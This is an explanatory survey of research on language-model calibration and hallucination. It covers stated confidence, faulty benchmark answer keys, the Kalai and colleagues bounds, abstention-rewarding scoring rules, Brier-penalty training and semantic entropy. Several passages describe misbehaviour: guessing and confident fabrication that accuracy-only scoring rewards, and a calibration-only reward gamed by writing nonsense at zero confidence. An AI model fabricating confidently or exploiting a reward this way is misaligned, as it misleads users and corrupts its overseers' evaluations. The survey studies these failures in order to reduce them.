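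OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the base model's good calibration to its training objective, log loss. Reinforcement learning can make a model deviate from that objective.

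Log loss calibrates base models, even though it made the image classifiers of 2017 overconfident. The difference is probably due to the training data. Those classifiers ended up labelling nearly all their training images correctly. A base model sees most of its training text only a few times at most and keeps making errors on it, so excess confidence raises its loss.

Post-training does not necessarily destroy the information in token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning looked badly calibrated, but that rescaling its probabilities with a single temperature largely corrected the problem.

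Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three question sets. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

### Hard questions and easy ones

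In a larger, preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and got 79% of the answers right.

The average hides errors in both directions. The models were mostly underconfident on easy science questions and reading passages, and many were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test. GPT-4o got 36% of these puzzles right with an average confidence of 86%. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%. A user who saw only the confidence would have rated GPT-4o slightly higher. (This set was small, with 86 puzzles left after Michael and colleagues removed those that some model had not answered in a usable form.)

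Question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, *LifeEval*, that varies difficulty alone. Given an American's sex and an age the person has reached, the model guesses the person's age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

Official life tables give the true probability for each guess. If the guess is k and the permitted error is r years, the probability is

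P = Σᵢ Sᵢqᵢ, for ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i from the age given, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age. Each answer can therefore have its own true probability, whereas ordinary tests only mark it right or wrong.

For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known that people are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the *hard–easy effect*. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If accuracy falls from 95% to 35% between two tests but confidence falls only from 88% to 65%, a model goes from 7 points of underconfidence to 30 points of overconfidence.

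Michael and colleagues measured the effect as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. The slope is near 0 when confidence follows difficulty closely and near 1 when confidence hardly changes with it. The last column below gives the share of responses that another language model judged to show strong evidence of specific figures from the life tables.

| Model | True probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Slope | Figures from life tables |
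|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 | 0.0% |

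The first four are reasoning models, and they did much better than the others. Across all 11 models, the correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. The three models with the lowest ECE may have done well partly because they had memorized life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never showed evidence of memorization and was still well calibrated, so memorization does not explain the whole advantage.

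### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks that challenge the best models tend to have more mistakes in their answer keys, because few people can check the answers. These mistakes make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.70 to each of 100 answers and gets 70 of them right. If the key is wrong for 15 of those 70, the measured accuracy is 55%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 0.15. Measured discrimination also falls, because some right answers with high confidence count as errors.

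Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. They accepted 668 questions as they were, repaired 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were valid. They compared models' results on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. Calibration error here is a variant of ECE that squares the gaps, on a scale from 0 to 100.

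| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repaired | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

The change was much larger on questions whose text or answer needed repair. GPT-5.2's accuracy on these rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Much of the apparent overconfidence on these questions therefore came from errors in the test.

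The repairs may somewhat overstate the effect. Experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to flag questions where the models' answers disagreed with the answer key. This flagging is more likely to find keys that mark a right answer wrong than keys that mark a wrong answer right.

Even after the repairs, every model had a large calibration error on the full set. Difficulty and accuracy cannot fully explain these errors, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar accuracy but calibration errors of 32 and 49. Zhai and colleagues also report a strong association between a model's confidence and faults in a question. This association might help benchmark makers decide which questions to check.

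### Questions about things that do not exist

A poorly calibrated model may still give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested this in four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, which means that a wrong answer usually had higher confidence than a right one.

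Mason and Anand describe a set of 200 questions, half of them answerable. Most of the answerable questions concern common facts, but 20 concern surprising ones, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats. The other half were meant to provoke fabrication, with 25 questions each about invented people or papers, invented historical events, invented citations, and the future or other things the model cannot know.

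A question about an invented syndrome implies that the syndrome exists and gives no hint that it might not. A model that accepts the premise can easily write a fluent description of the syndrome. Ordinary users also ask about things that do not exist, for instance when they misremember a name, but such questions rarely make up half of what they ask.

There is also some doubt about what the AUROC measures. For their other signals, Mason and Anand used it to measure how well the signal separated answerable from unanswerable questions, regardless of what the model replied. If they did the same for stated confidence, a model that wrote "there is no such syndrome" with 99% confidence would count as a confident fabricator. Such replies would have been common. Without any checking, the models responded acceptably to 75.8% of the 800 prompts (200 questions for each of four models), so about 194 responses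 were wrong. Even if all of those were responses to unanswerable questions, the other 206 of the 400 responses to such questions would have been acceptable. Mason and Anand report only a range of 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence, without the sample size or a result for each model.

Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy when they pooled the results for each question set. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, one of Mason and Anand's four models. Its average confidence was 89% on the logic puzzles, where it got 34% right, and 95% on the science questions, where it got 91% right. Its stated confidence was thus a weak guide to its accuracy, but the relationship between the two wasn't reversed. The reversal is best understood as a danger with false premises and small models.

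Mason and Anand got better results from the *entropy* of each token:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ ln pᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability of each token v that could come next. Entropy is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757. When they used entropy to choose 10% of the responses for checking and replaced the fabrications with abstentions, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 81.7%. Choosing the longest responses instead raised it to 79.2%.

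However, the direction of the signal varied. Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, probably because a name and a year in the usual format are easy to produce. Looking citations up in a bibliographic database worked better for detecting the invented ones. The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications in general have high or low entropy, so developers would have to check this on their own data before using entropy as a signal.

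### More knowledge or better awareness of its limits

A model can make fewer errors because it has learned more facts or because it declines more of the questions it would get wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most progress on factual questions has come from learning more facts. They suspect that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their true answers from their false ones.

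Some of their evidence comes from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models answer nearly all of them and make many errors. Models that err less often when they answer also decline many more questions, including some they would have answered correctly. No model combines high accuracy with a low error rate on the questions it attempts. This comparison supports their view that models' awareness is still poor, but it covers models at a single point in time, so it does not measure how much of the improvement between generations came from each source.

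Yona and colleagues collected published results on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. On realistic factual questions, the AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the share withheld was still about 28%, and it became small only at 0.95 or above.

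These figures may understate the difficulty. If the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer, then out of 100 questions the model gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are wrong.

Longer reasoning has not clearly solved the problem. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which it increased hallucinations or made models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They also cite evidence that reasoning models express their confidence better, which agrees with LifeEval. These findings are compatible because a model may report low confidence and still answer.

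Models may represent which answers are true, even though researchers haven't yet found a good way to extract this information. Yona and colleagues accept that looking for one is worthwhile, but they doubt that a single representation of truth covers the whole range of rare facts.

### Why a base model that matches its training text makes errors

Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for hallucinations in base models. They prove that a model that is bad at deciding whether a given statement is valid must also make errors at the harder task of writing true statements.

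Let V be the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The training text contains only valid statements, with probabilities p(x), and the model writes statement x with probability q(x). For the simpler task, half of the test statements come from the training distribution and half are random members of E. To turn the model into a classifier, accept a statement if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and call the accepted set A. If w is the classifier's error rate, then

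2w = p(not A) + |E ∩ A| / |E|

The last term is the share of false statements that the classifier accepts. Each accepted false statement has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the term is at most the model's probability of writing one.

The other term, p(not A), is the share of valid training text that the classifier rejects. Let δ be the gap between p(A) and q(A). Then p(not A) is at most q(not A) + δ. The model's probability of writing something in the rejected set, q(not A), has two parts: rejected false statements and rejected valid ones. There are at most |V| rejected valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding everything up gives

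model's error rate ≥ 2w − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose a person's birthday is absent from the training data and the training text always answers such questions with a date. A model with no information assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, so w is 1/2, and δ is 0 because it accepts none of them. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

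A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. It gives that reply a probability of 1, but the reply never appears in the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration, which can mislead because δ compares the model's probability of writing certain statements with how often they occur in the training text, not confidence with truth. A model that output "I don't know, and any date I named would have a 1 in 365 chance" would have a large δ, but its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model with well-calibrated stated confidence must hallucinate.

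Base models should have a small δ because they are trained to reduce log loss. If a model gives the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities lowers this loss. Training that reaches a minimum will therefore remove the gap, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

### Facts that occur once in training

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from others. Birthdays are an example. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the *singleton rate* s, the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

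error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of false answers to any question.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in a text occur only once, then roughly 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new. The model has no information about the new ones. It may correctly reproduce those that occurred once, which matter here because they indicate how many others are missing.

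With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples, 364 false dates per person and δ = 0, the bound is about 18%. A second result shows that some efficient learning method achieves an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is near the best possible for a model with δ = 0.

Missing facts are only one source of error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found the single D. The question contained all the information needed to answer it, so a better method could remove the error without new facts.

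### A scoring rule for "I don't know"

The bounds apply to base models, and developers could use post-training to teach a model to decline questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

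Under accuracy-only scoring, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 1 in 365.

Now let a wrong answer cost c points. The expected score of an answer is p − (1 − p)c, which is positive when

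p > c/(1 + c)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set c/(1 + c) equal to t and solve for c. This gives

c = t/(1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3 points, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. Kalai and colleagues, however, give the penalty for 0.75 as 2 points.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. For each of the other 400, both have a best guess with a 25% chance of being right. The first model declines to answer these questions, while the second guesses and gets about 100 right and 300 wrong.

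| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 600 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 600 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 600 | −200 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 600 | −2,000 |

A developer who selects models by accuracy would choose the second model. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty to established benchmarks and stating the threshold, t, in each question's instructions. The best strategy is then to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t, whatever the value of t. Evaluators can test whether a model follows this strategy by changing t, without asking for a numerical confidence.

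### Objections to the theory and the rule

Kalai and colleagues argue against the view of some writers that hallucinations are inevitable, which would make changes to scoring of little use. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is of little use outside its list. The simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that a general assistant would similarly become less useful if its error rate were made very low.

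Letting models search for facts reduces hallucinations, but a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and scoring based only on accuracy still rewards a guess when that happens. Yona and colleagues add that a model needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and whether to trust the results.

The argument about post-training has weaker support than the theorem about base models. It shows what accuracy-only tests reward, and developers plausibly respond to those rewards. But Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which a developer adopted the new scoring and produced a model that hallucinated less.

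The rule also relies on graders who can recognize wrong answers. If a grader accepts a convincing fabrication, the fabrication earns a point. Mason and Anand prove a related result for training. If a supervisor lacks the resources to check an answer and sees the same text whether it is true or false, the reward is the same in both cases and cannot teach the model to tell them apart. Errors in the answer key can also penalize right answers. At a threshold of 0.9, a model loses 10 points when its right answer is marked wrong, compared with 1 point under accuracy-only scoring, so benchmarks like HLE would need corrected answer keys before they could use high penalties.

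Finally, a scoring rule can reward a model for using its confidence well, but this helps little if that confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question in a group, it should answer them all at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. Declining them all avoids the 40% of answers that would be wrong, but also loses the 60% that would be right.

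Yona and colleagues propose that the model answer such questions and express its doubt. Its wording should match its internal uncertainty, so that "I'm not sure" means it might well give a different answer if asked again. They would reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently. This approach keeps the right answers available, though users must still check the doubtful ones. Users would get no warning of a false answer that the model would give every time. Yona and colleagues expect only further gains in knowledge to reduce such errors.

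## Training language models to predict their own accuracy

Developers can record which questions a language model answers correctly and train the model to predict whether it will be right. After this training, the model's confidence predicts its accuracy much better on questions like those in the training set. On other questions, its confidence is usually still more reliable than what it would state without the training, but it tends to be high for errors that the model makes consistently.

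### Two ways to train confidence

The simpler method is *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on a specific task. Developers give the model many questions with known answers, mark its replies, and train it to output a high number for the questions it gets right and a low one for the rest. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues, used this method to train models to predict the probability that they could answer a question correctly, without seeing a proposed answer. The method worked well and partly carried over to other tasks, but calibration on those tasks was a problem.

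The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer and subtract the answer's Brier score:

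reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

### Why the reward favours accurate confidence

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

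The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 20% chance, their highest possible expected rewards are 0.49 and 0.04. Stating a confidence of 0.95 for the first answer lowers its expected reward to 0.43.

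If the penalty were used alone, a model could avoid it by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0. At the best confidence, the penalty averages p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had this weakness. Adding z to the reward removes it, because nonsense still earns 0 while any answer with a chance of being right can earn more.

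Log loss cannot replace the squared penalty here. For an answer with an even chance of being correct and a confidence of 0.5, the average log penalty is 0.69, which exceeds the expected correctness reward of 0.5, so the model would again score higher by giving a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues show that other proper scoring rules can work if their penalties are bounded.

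The new reward changes how much the model gains from greater accuracy. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the best expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the usual reward, each improvement adds 0.1.

### Results in and out of the training domain

In practice, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

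| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

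The separate classifier is a second language model, fine-tuned to predict whether the first one's answers are right. It did nearly as well as the model trained with the new reward on HotpotQA, but its AUROC dropped on the other datasets. The model trained with the penalty kept its AUROC there, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. When it gave several different answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right.

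Most of the improvement came from training with the penalty. Damani and colleagues also prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. For the model trained with the usual reward, this analysis lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Ten models that predict accuracy before answering

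In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from their own results. They fine-tuned ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Yax et al. reserved whole topics for testing. For medicine these were ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and for arithmetic, multiplications by a one-digit number.

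Each question had 4 or 10 options, and a model assigns a probability to each. Yax and colleagues define the model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. They also measure how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

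Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, because the formula for consistency doesn't use the correct answer. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if not.

The models were trained to predict their own accuracy, and the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy on the reserved topics rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of this gain may come from a change in method, since Yax and colleagues asked the models for a percentage before training but read the trained confidence from the network's final activations.

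### Telling accuracy and consistency apart

For each test set, Yax and colleagues compared how strongly trained confidence correlated with accuracy and with consistency. On the reserved medical topics, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence was high on questions it nearly always got right, but also on many where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On the reserved arithmetic questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

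The other models showed the same pattern. On average, confidence's correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency for academic subjects and medicine, but 0.27 higher for arithmetic. Yax and colleagues suspected that arithmetic differed because the reserved multiplications resembled the training questions, whereas ophthalmology was not among the topics in the medical training set. They therefore tested the arithmetic-trained models on academic subjects and medicine, where confidence followed consistency more closely.

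They also measured how far each test question was from the 100 most similar training questions, using a separate model that represents texts as lists of numbers. Confidence tended to be closer to accuracy for questions similar to the training data and closer to consistency for dissimilar ones.

The order of learning fits this explanation. On academic and medical questions, the models' confidence at first tracked the consistency of their answers. With more training, it matched their accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it never did so on topics held out of training. The models had apparently learned how often they answered particular questions correctly, which is little help in predicting their accuracy on new ones.

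A model computes its answer probabilities from its last layer, so confidence read there might copy consistency from the output. Yax and colleagues retrained all the models with the readout in the middle of the network. Confidence still followed consistency on academic and medical questions, so that result doesn't depend on copying from the last layer. On arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency almost disappeared.

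### Why consistent errors get high confidence

Training to minimize squared error explains the pattern. Under this loss, the best prediction is the model's average accuracy on all the questions it cannot tell apart. Suppose that the consistency of its answers is the only useful signal on a new topic, and that its favoured option has a probability of 0.97 on a set of questions. If that option is correct for 80% of them, and the correct option has a probability of 0.01 on the rest, the best prediction for every question is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.78. This is correct on average, but questions the model consistently gets wrong receive the same prediction as those it consistently gets right.

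The same reasoning explains why Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25% on the medical questions, although its real accuracy was often near zero. When the model assigns equal probability to all four options, its expected accuracy is 25%. If it does better than chance, its average accuracy is higher when it strongly favours one option. To predict less than 25%, it would need a sign that the favoured option is wrong.

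Consistency is still useful for finding errors, because models often spread their probability over several options when they lack the answer. The results come from small models that answered without reasoning, so they don't show whether a larger model could find some of its consistent errors by working through the question again.

### High confidence before reinforcement learning

Another difficulty with reinforcement learning is that a model can learn only from the confidence values it outputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. The size of the training update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model outputs it. A value of 0.3 might be ideal for a hard problem, but if the model outputs it once in 1,000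 responses, training will barely reinforce it.

After training with the reward of Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B still used only a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of responses that were right. If 60% were right, the target is 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They balance the examples so each target value is equally common, and they train the model to imitate the reasoning only in right responses.

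| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | General questions, ECE | General questions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

All training used mathematics problems. On general questions, fine-tuning alone nearly halved ECE but worsened discrimination. The combination also improved the average ECE and AUROC for four other reward functions. On general questions, ECE was still between 0.17 and 0.19 for all five reward functions.

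### Using agreement as the training target

Developers often have no answer key for the questions a model receives in use. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the agreement between a model's responses as the training signal. The researchers sample 32 responses to each question, treat the most common answer as correct, and use each answer's frequency as the target for its confidence. They tested this on a version of Qwen3-8B that they had first trained on mathematics with the squared penalty. On Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions, the extra training lowered ECE from 0.730 to 0.290 and raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.86.

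This method teaches the model to report consistency. If 30 of the 32 responses give the same wrong answer, the target for that answer is 0.94. Training can make the problem worse, since rewarding the most common answer makes it more common and raises its target again. To slow this loop, Zhang and colleagues take their targets from a running average of earlier answer frequencies. They prove that their calibration objective is close to the ideal one when answer frequency is close, on average, to the true chance of being right. The proof gives little assurance on topics where consistent errors are common.

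*From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) includes consistency in the training target even though the correct answers are available. If ten sampled responses all give the same wrong answer, the target is 0.25, and if they give ten different wrong answers, it is 0. The model therefore learns to be more confident in errors that it makes consistently. Even so, on two familiar datasets, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 7.8% with this target, compared with 14.8% with a target based only on the share of correct responses. Its AUROC was also slightly higher with the target that included consistency. This may be because a model can more easily match a target that depends on consistency, the signal that Yax and colleagues found to transfer.

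### Conflicting results on transfer

Studies that used the squared penalty disagree about how well calibration transfers. The table gives average results outside the training domain. The last row gives the average across five factual datasets before the training on agreement.

| Study | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
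| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* | Mathematics | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics | 14.7% | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The difficulty of the test questions explains much of the conflict. Average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level. In the four rows, that sum is 0.77, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.82. If nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence, average confidence was about the same in every test, and ECE was worst where the questions were hardest. AUROC varied much less. The studies also differ in their starting models and datasets, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

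These results are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues. ECE and AUROC pool consistent and scattered errors, so a model whose confidence tracks only the consistency of its answers can reach a moderate AUROC by detecting the scattered errors.

### Confidence after a model's knowledge changes

Trained confidence may also become outdated when developers train a model on new text. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* using *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different stages of its first training. They fine-tuned early checkpoints of three models to state their confidence in an answer, then applied the same fine-tuning to later checkpoints.

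Checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 7B mostly get the same questions right, so the training may have lasted less well than its results on later checkpoints suggest. On a trivia dataset, AUROC on later checkpoints was 0.880, compared with 0.890 after fine-tuning on those checkpoints themselves, but an early checkpoint's confidence scores, reused without any change, still reached 0.839.

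Wang and colleagues therefore selected questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. Confidence should be higher for the checkpoint with the right answer. After fine-tuning on early checkpoints, it was higher for 61% to 67% of the trivia questions, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning on the later checkpoints raised this to between 67% and 69%.

On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, confidence trained on early checkpoints identified the right answer more often than answer frequency did (70% to 74% versus 66% to 67%). This seems to conflict with the finding that trained confidence mainly follows consistency, but the tasks differ. Here, the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and the models saw a proposed answer before stating their confidence, so they could also judge its plausibility.

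Another test on the trivia questions supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues showed an early checkpoint the answers of later ones and had it state its confidence in them. It identified the right answer 65% to 66% of the time, about as often as the later checkpoints did with the same fine-tuning. Much of the apparent self-knowledge may therefore have been knowledge about the answers, which the early checkpoint already had.

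## Repeated sampling and answers that are wrong every time

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it may answer differently when someone repeats a question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. A user who didn't know that could still have seen that at least two were wrong, because the three dates were different.

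Methods that measure disagreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question detect many false answers, often more than methods that use token probability or stated confidence. They cannot detect errors that the model repeats every time.

### Semantic entropy

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so a useful score has to compare meanings. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this in three steps.

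First, the model answers the same question several times, typically ten. Next, a program sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either one is a true reply to the question, the other must be true as well. A second language model judges this. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The last step computes the entropy over the groups:

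H = −Σₖ (nₖ/M) ln(nₖ/M)

Here M is the number of answers and nₖ is the number in group k. Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia split into seven for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they all name Canberra or all name Sydney.

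This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version replaces the share nₖ/M with the token probability of the answers in group k, adjusted for length and rescaled so that the values for all groups add up to 1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the two versions work about equally well.

The entropy depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answered KRAS G12D. These answers differ by only one letter but belong in different groups. In another case, the program separated answers that were compatible. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program groups two answers only if each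 entails the other, and the year does not entail the full date, so it separated them and the entropy wrongly indicated uncertainty.

### Tests of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues ran the first large test of the method, using six models and five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary mathematics. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld any passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few errors when given them.

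They compared semantic entropy with three other scores. One was ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. Another was Kadavath and colleagues' *P(True)*, which uses the token probability of "True". In this test, the prompt also included the model's own sampled answers and up to 20 marked examples. The third was a classifier trained on the model's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

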